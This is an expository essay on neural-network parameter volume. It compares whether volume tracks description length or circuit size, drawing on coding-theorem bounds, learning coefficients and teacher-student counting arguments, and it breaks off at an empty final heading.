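# Parameter volume in neural networks and the kind of complexity it tracks

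## Parameter volume and the different meanings of simple

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. They start out random, and training shifts them gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute one function, meaning a rule from inputs to outputs, but many settings can produce the same function. A function's parameter volume is the share of all settings that produce it. Some functions have a large share, while others have almost none.

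Parameter volume might help explain why trained networks tend to do well on new data, which is an old puzzle because a large network can fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the volume hypothesis, which holds that functions that generalise well take up far more of parameter space and that training selects among well-fitting settings roughly in proportion to their volume. They think the strongest version, in which training amounts to a random draw weighted only by fit and starting distribution, is probably false for real networks. Weaker versions still need to explain which functions have the most volume. The usual answer is "the simple ones", but "simple" can mean short to write down or quick to compute, and a function can be one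 without being the other.

### Counting settings

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes a setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. The map turns a probability distribution over settings, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a box, into a distribution over functions, where P(f) is the probability that a random setting computes f. The number of bits needed to pick f out in parameter space is −log₂ P(f), so a function computed by one setting in 1,024 takes 10 bits.

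A network with one neuron and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is small enough to work through by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Let each weight be −1, 0 or 1, and let b be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. There are then 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 parameter settings, all equally likely, and 16 possible functions of two bits.

When b = 1.5, the sum is positive on every input unless both weights are −1 and both inputs are 1. Eight of the nine weight pairs therefore give the constant 1, and the ninth gives NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. When b = 0.5, the four pairs with no negative weight give the constant 1, and the other five each give a different function. The two negative values of b give the same functions with output 0s and 1s swapped. Each of the two constants therefore has 12 settings, so P(f) = 1/3 and the volume cost is about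 1.6 bits. Twelve other functions, including AND, OR and "copy x₁", have one setting each, so their volume cost is about 5.2 bits. XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ, and its negation have no settings, because no single neuron of this kind can compute them, whatever its weights.

Even in this toy example, the draw favours functions that anybody would call simple. But the example doesn't separate the different meanings of "simple". A constant is simple in several senses, because it has a short description, needs no real computation and never changes its output. "Copy x₁" needs no gate and AND needs one, yet the two are equally likely to be drawn.

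Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same count on a bigger network, with 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The truth table of a 7-bit function has 128 entries, each zero or one, so there are 2^128 such functions. They drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and recorded how often each function appeared. The frequencies fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank. If that curve continues to the rarest functions, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is a large extrapolation because 10^10 draws can only show about the top ten. Switching between uniform and Gaussian parameters barely changed the curve.

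### Volume within a tolerance, and the learning coefficient

Counting works here because the outputs are discrete, but most networks output real numbers, which almost never match a target exactly. In the one-parameter network f(x) = wx, with w drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of drawing exactly 0.5, or any other value, is zero. Every function then has P(f) = 0, and −log₂ P(f) is infinite. The chance of drawing w within 0.01 of 0.5 is 1 in 100, which corresponds to 6.6 bits. For real-valued functions, one therefore measures V(ε), the share of parameter settings that produce a function within some tolerance ε of the target.

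*From SLT to AIT*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes two conventions for deciding which networks are close enough to count toward the volume. One averages the error over the training distribution. The other requires a small error on every input that might come up, which is needed for claims about data unlike the training data. A network that labels animals correctly in outdoor photographs but wrongly in indoor ones could count toward the first volume but not the second.

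Scherlis and Belrose estimate the "local volume" of a trained network, meaning the parameter settings one can reach from it in a straight line without its behaviour changing by more than the tolerance. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance of random starting parameters landing in that region at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits, nearly 40 for each parameter. Their estimator tends to underestimate volume, so the true number of bits could well be lower. The estimate also covers only the region around one trained network, whereas P(f) is the total probability of all the settings that produce f. For example, reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their weights, gives a new setting with the same function. A layer of 40 neurons has about 10^48 orderings, and counting them all could lower the figure by up to 159 bits.

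V(ε) depends on the choice of ε, which is awkward for a measure of complexity. The learning coefficient removes the dependence by looking at the rate of shrinkage instead. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ as ε goes to zero,

leaving aside a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases. Here ε bounds how far the average loss rises above its minimum. In bits, the cost is −λ log₂ ε plus a constant, so halving an already small error takes λ more bits. When the loss is an ordinary bowl in d parameters, λ = d/2. The network f(x) = wx with squared error is a case of this: an error below ε confines w to an interval of width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2.

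The minima of neural networks mostly aren't ordinary bowls. Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each, w₁² + w₂² and w₁² · w₂⁴. The low-loss region of the first is a disc whose area is proportional to the tolerance ε, so λ = 1. The second loss is small whenever either parameter is near zero, so its low-loss region extends along both axes, and λ = 1/4. With both parameters between −1 and 1 and ε = 1/10,000, about one setting in 13,000 has a loss below ε for the first function, compared with about one in five for the second.

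These exponents describe one minimum and its surroundings. The global learning coefficient describes the whole parameter space. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, identify it as the smallest of the local values among the best minima, because the region with the most volume dominates the total as ε shrinks. Weighting the volume by a positive prior density, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) does, normally changes c but not λ. λ is a limited stand-in for volume because it is only a slope. Two functions with the same λ can differ hugely in c, and c may determine which one is more common at the tolerances people care about. This is partly why Scherlis and Belrose measure V(ε) itself.

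### Six ways to be simple

The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard result that changing the programming language, or universal machine, shifts K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on f, because a program written for one machine can run on another if it includes an interpreter. The constant is negligible for large functions but may not be for the 128-bit tables of the 7-input network. No algorithm computes K in general, so experiments need a substitute.

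K also ignores time. A program that finishes after 10^100 steps counts the same as an equally long one that finishes at once. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey the variants that repair this. The best known is Levin's, the minimum over programs of

length in bits + log₂(number of steps),

under which running a thousand times longer costs only ten extra bits. Goldberg and colleagues define it for strings, and *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives its range there: at least the logarithm of the string's length, because writing the string out takes that long, and at most about the length plus its logarithm. For a function of n bits it is more telling to count the steps on a single input, since printing a whole truth table takes 2^n steps even for a constant. A stricter relative, the KT measure,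 adds the time itself and not its logarithm. Allender, Grochow and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems*, define it as program length plus the steps needed to produce any one requested bit of the table. Time is free in K, nearly free in Levin's measure, and full price in KT.

Runtime by itself is the total number of steps a program takes on a sequential machine. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that each take one or two bits and output one. Circuits have two separate measures in place of runtime, size and serial depth. Circuit size is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, which in a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, however many gates run in parallel.

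Sensitivity is how often the output changes when one input bit flips, and its definition doesn't involve programs or gates. Valle Pérez and colleagues compute it as an average over all inputs and all single-bit flips, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is the usual experimental substitute for K. To compute it, one writes the truth table as a string, scans it from left to right, and cuts it each time a new phrase appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the number of phrases over a forward and a backward scan, then multiply by the logarithm of the string's length. The result depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, and the measure scores the digits of π like random digits, although a short program prints them. In their 7-bit sample, all the measures were positively correlated to some degree but picked up different regularities, so a plot of P(f) against any one of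 them gives little evidence about which one volume tracks.

### Inequalities between the measures

Two standard inequalities tie the computational measures together. A circuit of s gates has a description of about s log s bits. Number the inputs and the gates; then for each gate write down its type and the numbers of the two wires that feed it, at roughly log₂ s bits apiece. Add a fixed program that reads such a list and evaluates it, and the result computes f. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (2022) allows 10 s log s bits for an encoding of this kind, constants included. So a small circuit implies a short description:

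K(f) ≤ about s log s.

The second inequality goes from programs to circuits. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, proved that t steps of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer with a read-write head on a tape, become a logic network with on the order of t log t gates and depth on the order of t. The obstacle is that the head's position at, say, step 500 can depend on the input, so nobody can wire that step in advance. The solution, which *oblivious turing machines and a crock* (2009) lays out in two stages, is to rebuild the machine so that its head follows the same path on every input, which costs the factor of log t, and then to lay down a fixed handful of gates for each step. A fast program implies a small circuit:

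s ≤ about t log t.

Neither implication holds in reverse. A short description does not guarantee a small circuit. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits, so most functions need on the order of 2^n/n gates. A short program can find one that needs nearly that many by going through the n-bit truth tables in order and stopping at the first one that no circuit with fewer than 2^n/(10n) gates computes. The program consists of a few lines and the number n, but at n = 30 the function it finds needs over three million gates, and at n = 100 it needs more than any physical device could hold.

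That function is contrived, and the program that finds it is extremely slow. For functions that people can describe explicitly and might want to compute, the gap is mostly conjecture. Goldberg and colleagues place the current frontier at two-layer threshold circuits, a discrete analogue of small neural networks. Even for these circuits, nobody has yet proved that any explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates.

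The reverse of the second inequality fails for a different reason. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, and the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated. Suppose the circuit for length n ignores its input and outputs 1 exactly when the nth computer program eventually halts. Every circuit in this family computes a constant, so it is as small as a circuit can be, but no program computes the whole family, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The failure is milder for a fixed n, because a program can store the circuit's wiring list and evaluate the gates one at a time in not much more than s steps, but that program is as long as the list.

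So circuit size behaves like length and time taken together. *A note on dimensions of polynomial size circuits* gives two bounds that support this. KT is at most about s(log s + n), where s is circuit size, and s is at most about the cube of KT. No such two-way bound holds between circuit size and K.

Sensitivity is different from these other meanings of simple. For example, a function can output 0 unless its first ten bits are all 1, in which case it looks up the remaining bits in a random table. Fewer than one in 500 single-bit flips change its output, but it still needs exponentially many gates.

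### Functions on which the measures disagree

Four functions of n bits illustrate the disagreements. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. The lookup table is random. The last function uses a simple rule that turns one n-bit string into another with about n gates in a few layers. It applies the rule T times, each time to the previous result, and outputs the first bit of the final string. The entries for it assume that the rule scrambles its input well and has no shortcut. Some rules do have a shortcut. For example, adding 1 a million times is the same as adding a million.

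| Measure | Constant | Parity | Random lookup table | Simple step, iterated T times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | minimal | one line of code | about 2^n bits | a few lines, plus at most about log₂ T bits |
| Circuit size | at most 1 gate | n − 1 XOR gates | about 2^n/n gates | about T × n gates, up to a ceiling near 2^n/n |
| Size as an OR of ANDs | trivial | 2^(n−1) terms | exponentially many terms | exponentially many terms |
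| Serial depth | 0 | about log₂ n | about n | about T, at any feasible size |
| Runtime on one input | minimal | about n | about n with direct access to the table, up to 2^n on a tape | about T × n |
| Levin's measure | minimal | one line, plus about log₂ n | about 2^n | a few lines, plus about 2 log₂ T + log₂ n |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 1, the maximum | about 1/2 | about 1/2 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | minimal | low once n is large | near the maximum | near the maximum |

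Parity has a short program and a small circuit but the highest possible sensitivity, so its measured volume is a natural test of whether sensitivity matters. Its circuit size depends heavily on which gates are allowed. At n = 100, 99 XOR gates are enough. An OR of ANDs needs 2^99 terms, because flipping any bit changes the answer, so each AND must check all 100 bits and covers only one input. Furst, Saxe and Sipser and, independently, Ajtai proved in the early 1980s that with any fixed number of layers, the number of AND and OR gates needed still grows faster than any polynomial in n. Threshold gates can compute parity in two layers with only n + 1 gates. A threshold gate fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes some level, much as a neuron does, so it is the sensible gate to count for neural networks.

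The random table is the reverse of the iterated step. It is enormous to write down and quick to consult, so a bias towards shallow or fast functions alone would give it no particular penalty. The iterated step has a short program and is expensive in nearly every other respect. With T at a million, Levin's measure rises by about 40 bits, while the obvious circuit gains millions of gates in a stack a million steps deep. (Any function of n bits has a circuit of depth only a little over n, namely the giant OR of ANDs, but that circuit is exponentially large. Hence "at any feasible size" in the table.)

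Lempel-Ziv complexity gives the iterated step a score close to the random table's rather than parity's. It fails as a proxy for description length on exactly the functions where description length and circuit size diverge, so an experiment that scores functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity alone can't show which of the two volume tracks.

The distinction matters most for networks that learn to search, meaning that they try many plans or answers and keep the best. A search procedure takes few lines to write but can take a vast number of steps to run. If volume follows description length, random parameters should be more likely to produce search than a long list of memorised answers, but this may not hold if volume follows circuit size, depth or runtime.

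## The case that volume tracks description length

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, explained the intuition for this view in the discussion under the post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. When a function has a large volume, most of the network's parameters can change without affecting what it computes, so a description of the function can leave them out. If the volume is small, nearly every parameter has to be right, and writing out the whole network may be about the shortest way to describe the function. So the larger a function's volume, the shorter its description should be.

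In a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse puts the claim more strongly, saying that the chance that a random parameter setting computes f falls exponentially as K(f) grows. This would explain why the number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. A polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, will probably do badly on new points, while a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well. Every setting of the polynomial's coefficients gives a different polynomial, whereas a network can compute some functions with a great many of its parameters free to vary and others with hardly any.

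### Compressing a function by its volume

The mathematical support comes from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974 for a universal machine running random programs. If coin flips choose the program, the probability of getting a particular output x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The probability can't be lower than 2^(−K(x)), because coin flips produce that shortest program with exactly that probability. Proving that it can't be much higher is harder.

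A feedforward network isn't a universal machine. But Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, showed that the upper limit on probability still holds, in a weaker form, for any computable map from a finite set of settings to a set of outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues then applied it to the parameter-function map. The proof is a recipe for compressing f:

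1. Store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so that the number of settings is finite. The 7-input network from the sampling experiment has 2,001 parameters. At 32 bits each, that makes 2^64,032 settings.
2. Write a program that goes through all the settings, runs the network on every input each time, and counts how often each function comes up. This gives P(f) for every f. The program is short, because it only has to contain the network's architecture and the number of bits per parameter. It would never finish in practice, but K ignores time.
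3. Lay the functions end to end along a line of length 1, and give each one a stretch as long as its P(f). To name a function, write enough binary digits to pin down a spot inside its stretch. This takes at most two bits more than −log₂ P(f).
4. Join the digits to the counting program. The result is a program that finds f and then computes it.

For the single neuron with 36 settings, the constant 1 has a stretch of length 1/3 and a 3-digit name, while AND has a stretch of length 1/36 and a 7-digit name.

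The shortest program for f can't be longer than the one this recipe produces, so

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(map) + c,

where K(map) is the length of the description of the architecture and c is a small constant. Rearranged, this is an upper limit on volume:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + c).

The recipe gives a short program for every function of large volume, but the second step makes that program extremely slow, so the result concerns K and not one of the measures that also count running time.

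To get a formula that they can plot, Dingle and colleagues drop K(map), on the grounds that it is small next to K(f), and replace K(f) with a computable estimate such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. Two constants, a and b, absorb the errors this introduces:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b), with K(f) now standing for the estimate.

The constants a and b can both be predicted without fitting. By default, b is zero and a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest complexity of any output. For functions of 7 bits, the line therefore starts near 1 for the simplest functions and drops to 2^(−128) for the most complex.

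### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that the map is simple. Dingle and colleagues test a map that isn't, which multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s, then turns each entry of the result into a 0 or 1 according to its sign. The map is strongly biased, since fewer than 0.1% of the outputs account for more than half of the inputs. But the common outputs are no simpler than the rare ones. Writing down the matrix takes 1,024 bits and writing down any output takes only 32, so K(map) is far larger than the complexity of any output. When they instead built each matrix from a single row, shifted by one place for each new row, the bias towards simple outputs appeared only if that first row was simple.

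Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks pass this test. Describing an architecture takes a number of bits that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, while a typical function of n bits needs about 2^n bits. That is convincing for large n. At n = 7, where it's possible to count functions directly, any function has a table of only 128 bits, and the counting program would take hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language, so the strict inequality rules out nothing. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed terms are hard to determine except for very complex outputs, and they conjecture that the relationship holds far beyond the range where anyone can prove it. The good fit between the line and the measured frequencies of small networks is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem suggested but doesn't guarantee.

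Three further conditions are easy to meet: there must be many more parameter settings than functions, there must be many functions, and the map must be nonlinear. The last condition is that the map must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which are simple but which a compression measure would score as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this perhaps the least understood of the conditions. As evidence that networks satisfy it, they report finding no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity. They also expect that networks can't predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator.

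This condition matters for choosing between the meanings of "simple", because it excludes functions like the scrambling rule applied a million times. If random networks often computed such functions, that would be strong evidence for description length over circuit size. Their absence fits the bound and a bias towards small circuits equally well.

### The network's own code

Lucius Bushnaq, in *From SLT to AIT* (2025), connects volume to prediction error. The result concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts by treating all parameter settings in some region as equally credible. As labelled examples arrive, it raises the weight of settings that gave the correct labels a high probability and lowers the weight of the others. Its prediction is the weighted average over all settings. Suppose that one setting predicts well, and let V(ε) be the share of settings whose log-probabilities stay within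 ε of that setting's on every possible input. After D examples, with errors measured in bits,

learner's total error ≤ good predictor's total error + D·ε − log₂ V(ε).

The proof starts from the probability that the learner assigns to the whole sequence of labels, which is the average of the probabilities that all the settings assign to it. Counting every setting outside the share V(ε) as zero can only lower this average. Each remaining setting assigns the sequence at least 2^(−D·ε) times the probability that the good predictor assigns to it. Taking minus the logarithm of the resulting bound gives the three terms.

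For example, if the volume cost is 10,000 bits at ε = 0.001, the learner does worse than the good predictor by at most 11,000 bits over a million examples, or about a hundredth of a bit per example. Because V(ε) here requires a close match on every input, the bound holds even if the examples don't come from one fixed distribution. It doesn't cover gradient descent, the usual training method, except to the extent that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian updating.

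Bushnaq proves a matching result for a learner that averages over computer programs, where the program's length takes the place of −log₂ V(ε). All the programs have the same total length, say 1,000 bits, and start with equal probability. If a predictor's shortest program has 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so at least 2^900 of the 2^1,000 programs implement that predictor, a share of at least 2^(−100). The shorter the program, the larger this guaranteed share. The 900 free bits correspond to the free parameters in Skalse's argument.

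In networks, volume cost plays the role that program length plays in Bushnaq's other result, and the third step of the compression recipe turns it into a code that describes f in about −log₂ P(f) bits. If f has discrete outputs, a Bayesian learner that takes its prior from the network's volumes and sees the correct output for every possible input has a total error of exactly −log₂ P(f) bits, because the probabilities it assigns to the successive outputs multiply to P(f).

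Volume cost is therefore always a description length, in a language that the architecture defines. The disagreement is about how far that language differs from a general programming language. The coding-theorem bound limits the difference in one direction, because a program can simulate the network's language by including a description of the network, which adds a fixed length. Bushnaq expects something similar to hold for real-valued networks, but doubts that arbitrary architectures can simulate a universal machine with only a fixed added length.

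### Simple functions with little volume

Commenters under Skalse's post objected that the bound holds in only one direction. A function with a large volume must have a short description, but one with a short description may have any volume, including zero. They added that the bound would also hold for a network that could compute only linear functions. The objection undermines the second half of Skalse's intuition, because a function with a small volume takes many bits to describe by its parameters but may have a much shorter description that doesn't involve them.

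An experiment on a single neuron supports the commenters. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) took a neuron with 7 inputs, stored its weights in 3 bits each, and found that its common functions were simple, as expected. But one neuron can compute only about 8 billion of the 2^128 functions of 7 bits. Parity isn't among them, so it has zero volume in this network even though a one-line program can compute it.

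An explanation of generalisation needs the missing direction, that functions with short programs have large volume. If parity produced the training data, a learner that used this neuron's volumes as its prior would never find it, however short its program. Bigger networks can compute parity, but they still can't compute every function with a short program. The function of 100 bits that no circuit of feasible size computes has a program of a few lines, and its volume is zero in every network that anyone could build.

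Dingle and colleagues recovered part of the missing direction by looking at the settings as well as the functions. Most random settings are incompressible strings of bits. But if a simple function lies Δ bits below the line, every setting that produces it must be compressible by about Δ bits, and only about one string in 2^Δ is. Summing over all shortfalls of Δ bits or more, the chance that a random draw yields a function at least that far below the line is at most about 2^(1−Δ), which is 1 in 512 for Δ = 10. In several maps, including the two-layer network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, the measured probability fell at roughly this rate as Δ increased.

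A function drawn by choosing parameters at random will therefore usually have a volume close to what its description length predicts. This limits only the total probability of the exceptions and doesn't rule out any particular function being one. The target in a learning problem comes from the world, not from such a draw, so it could easily be an exception.

The same paper describes the exceptions as simple patterns that the map is "not good at generating" and gives an example from RNA, a molecule whose sequence of letters determines how it folds. Two folded shapes of length 15 are both symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as likely as the other. The rarer shape contains isolated single bonds, which do not form easily in RNA. Such exceptions are common enough that *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats an abundance of simple but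 improbable outputs as a sign that a map has the bias.

### Copying bits and recognising palindromes

Skalse accepted the objection and gave examples. A fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer before, has great difficulty learning to copy a string of bits from its input to its output. If it trains only on odd numbers, it won't reliably copy even ones. The last binary digit of an odd number is always 1, so the network doesn't learn to copy that digit from the training data, and learning to copy the other digits doesn't help. A programmer can write "output bit i equals input bit i, for every i" in a single line, but the network has no way to express "for every i" and must learn the weights for each position separately. Skalse said the same of recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions.

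A symmetry argument shows how large the gap is. In a fully connected network whose weights all come independently from the same distribution, all input positions are equivalent before training. Copying 100 bits in order must therefore have the same volume as copying them in any other fixed order. There are 100! orders, each gives a different function, and their volumes can't add up to more than 1. So the negative log volume of copying is at least log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, whatever the number of layers or neurons. A palindrome checker compares 50 pairs of positions, and it has the same volume as a function that compares the positions under any other pairing, so its negative log volume is at least 260 bits.

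In a general programming language, a program for copying in a random order has to list that order, so it is much longer than a program for copying in order. The network's code gives both the same length. This refutes the claim that every function with a short program has a large volume, at least for fully connected networks. It is consistent with the weaker coding-theorem bound, which only rules out volumes that are too large.

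Others who had promoted the description-length view made a similar concession. In the comments on *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, Chris Mingard, whose blog the post discusses, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity isn't the best measure here. Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, also leaves the exact measure open, but guesses that for fully connected networks it is the size of the smallest Boolean circuit "or something very close to that". Copying fits this guess only if the measure counts wires as well as gates, because a circuit can copy bits without gates.

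### The dispute over universal induction

The naming step in the compression recipe works for any probability distribution over functions, because there is always a code that gives the likely functions short names. In that sense every learner is biased towards simple functions, even one that assigns high probability to a particular random lookup table, so it is fair to ask whether "networks are biased towards simplicity" means anything.

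Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises this as a philosophical objection. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that averages over all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out, but many authors treat it as the standard that practical methods approximate. Mingard and colleagues (2025), who sampled the functions of random networks, saw a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and deep learning, because both keep every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

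Sterkenburg thinks the comparison with Solomonoff induction is nearly empty. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. Every computable predictor also counts as a finite approximation to Solomonoff induction, because one can always choose a universal machine that, within the limits on time and length, runs only that predictor. Sterkenburg grants that it would be interesting if networks resembled a particular compression algorithm, but one would still have to learn which kinds of data that bias suits.

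Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend the ideal but concede much of this. They agree that any starting distribution is a simplicity bias in some code and that "simple" can stand for any preference. They replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning the length of the shortest program that can produce something by drawing on all the information one already has. For example, someone with an internet connection can get the text of *Hamlet* with a short command but cannot get next year's sports results at all.

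The formal version runs Solomonoff induction on a universal machine that has access to a store of existing information. A rival predictor can provably beat this method by at most the number of bits its code contains about the data beyond what is in the store, plus a constant. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin if the test answers are written into it, but not if somebody designed it using only the information in the store, however ingenious the design. The store also makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, because it already includes any better machine that is available.

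The theorem is a good reason to regard universal induction as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing time, but it doesn't show that networks come near that ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues think modern AI systems roughly do, but they leave open whether parameter volume favours all short programs, which the description-length view requires.

That question has an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine if it is asked about a family of functions rather than a single one. Changing the machine shifts the description length K by at most a constant. For copying n bits, K grows by only about log₂ n, while the negative log₂ of the volume in a fully connected network grows at least as fast as log₂(n!). That lower bound is about 525 bits for n = 100 and more than 8,500 bits for n = 1,000, so for large enough n the gap exceeds any constant, and no choice of machine can remove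 it. A Bayesian learner that uses the network's volumes as its prior makes more prediction errors because of this gap.

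## The case that volume tracks circuit size

Skalse's guess that volume in fully connected networks follows the size of the smallest circuit has a simple counting argument behind it. Suppose that a network has M parameters of b bits each, and that fixing s of them is enough to make the network compute f, whatever values the other M − s take. Then at least 2^((M−s)b) of the 2^(Mb) settings compute f, so

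P(f) ≥ 2^(−sb).

The lower bound on a function's volume doesn't depend on the size of the network. In the 7-input network with 2,001 parameters of 32 bits, a function that needs only 50 of them has a volume of at least 2^(−1,600), and the same bound would hold in a network with two million parameters. If each gate of a circuit takes only a few parameters, then a function with a small circuit has a large volume.

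Free parameters make a function more likely to be drawn at random, just as the free bits after a short program make that program more likely. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this effect depends on the encoding. If the descriptions have no free bits at the end, a uniform draw from a list of them is no more likely to pick a given short description than a given long one.

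Neural networks are like descriptions padded to a fixed length. Zach Furman's 2026 post *Deep learning as program synthesis* compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a specific circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid and the learned weights to the configuration. The configuration takes the same space whether the circuit uses ten components or all of them, and the settings of unused components don't affect the circuit. Furman adds that feedforward networks can represent any polynomial-size Boolean circuit using polynomially many neurons. The comparison is weakest for the unused parts, because a spare component on a chip is disconnected, while a spare neuron in a fully connected network still sends its output to every neuron in the next layer.

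Mathematicians have worked out a similar problem for random Boolean formulas, which are trees of ANDs and ORs with variables or negated variables at the leaves. A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) derives a relation between a function's probability and the size of its smallest tree, for trees drawn uniformly as their size goes to infinity. The method treats the large trees for a function as expansions of its smallest ones. For example, x can expand into "x OR (x AND T)", where T can be any tree, just as an unused parameter can take any value.

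But the relation depends on how the trees are drawn. *And/or trees* (2015) describes how the distribution over functions behaves very differently when the trees have the shapes of random binary search trees instead of uniform shapes. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* covers processes that grow a formula level by level. Many of these tend to a uniform distribution over some set of functions, with no preference for small formulas within that set. So the argument has to be checked for each kind of network.

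### Narrow teachers and random students

Buzaglo and colleagues carried out the count for neural networks. They consider a narrow "teacher" network that produces the correct labels and a wider "student" network of the same depth. Both output a single yes or no. Each parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, and the student's parameters are sampled independently and uniformly. The activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output, must give 0 for an input of 0.

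The student computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons have the teacher's weights and the others have no influence. One way to get this is to set every weight from an idle neuron to an active one to zero. The weights going into idle neurons can then take any value. Counting the fixed parameters gives

−log₂ P(f) ≤ log₂ Q × (sum over layers of t·w + t),

where t is the teacher's width in a layer and w is the student's width in the layer below.

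For example, a student with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and one output has 1,103,001 parameters. Suppose each parameter has 16 possible values, or 4 bits. If a teacher with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each computes f, the formula gives 12,021 fixed parameters, about 1% of the student's total. These account for 48,084 bits.

This guarantees a large volume for any function that a narrow network can compute, which is the kind of lower bound that the coding theorem lacks. But neither result shows that a function without a small circuit has a small volume. Such a function could still have a large volume if it has a short description and the student is big enough to compute it.

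To connect volume with learning, Buzaglo and colleagues analyse a procedure called guess and check, which draws random parameter settings until one fits all the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is wrong on less than a share ε of new examples if the number of training examples N is larger than

(−ln P(f) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

This assumes that the teacher labels everything correctly and that the training and test examples are sampled independently from the same distribution. It also requires P(f) to be below 1/2 and δ below 1/5. The result holds because about 1/P(f) draws are enough to produce the teacher's function, so the procedure in effect chooses from a list of about 1/P(f) functions that doesn't depend on the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of examples fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Once N is somewhat above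 ln(1/P(f))/ε, probably no function on the list with an error rate of ε or more fits the training data.

In the example, about 333,000 training examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound that counted all of the student's parameters would require about 31 million examples. As examples are added beyond the threshold, parameter settings that generalise badly become an exponentially smaller share of those that fit the data, so a training method would generalise badly only if it consistently picked settings from that tiny share.

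No one knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher the bound would require for two image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNet50, given the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 2-bit parameters, the bound would explain an error of 30% for ResNet18 if there were a teacher with an eighth of its width and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50 and an error of 25%, the teacher would need a twentieth of the width and about 159,000 parameters. These sizes are plausible, but the usual training methods might not find such a network even if it exists.

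The theorem in this form also assumes that the training labels contain no mistakes. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) allows noisy labels, for networks with binary weights. It compares the smallest network that fits the training set with a random network that fits it. Both show "tempered" overfitting, meaning that fitting the noise makes their predictions worse but not useless. The proof uses a bound on the size of a threshold circuit that agrees with given labels. The random network gets the same kind of guarantee as the smallest one, which gives some support to the circuit-size view.

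### What idle neurons cost

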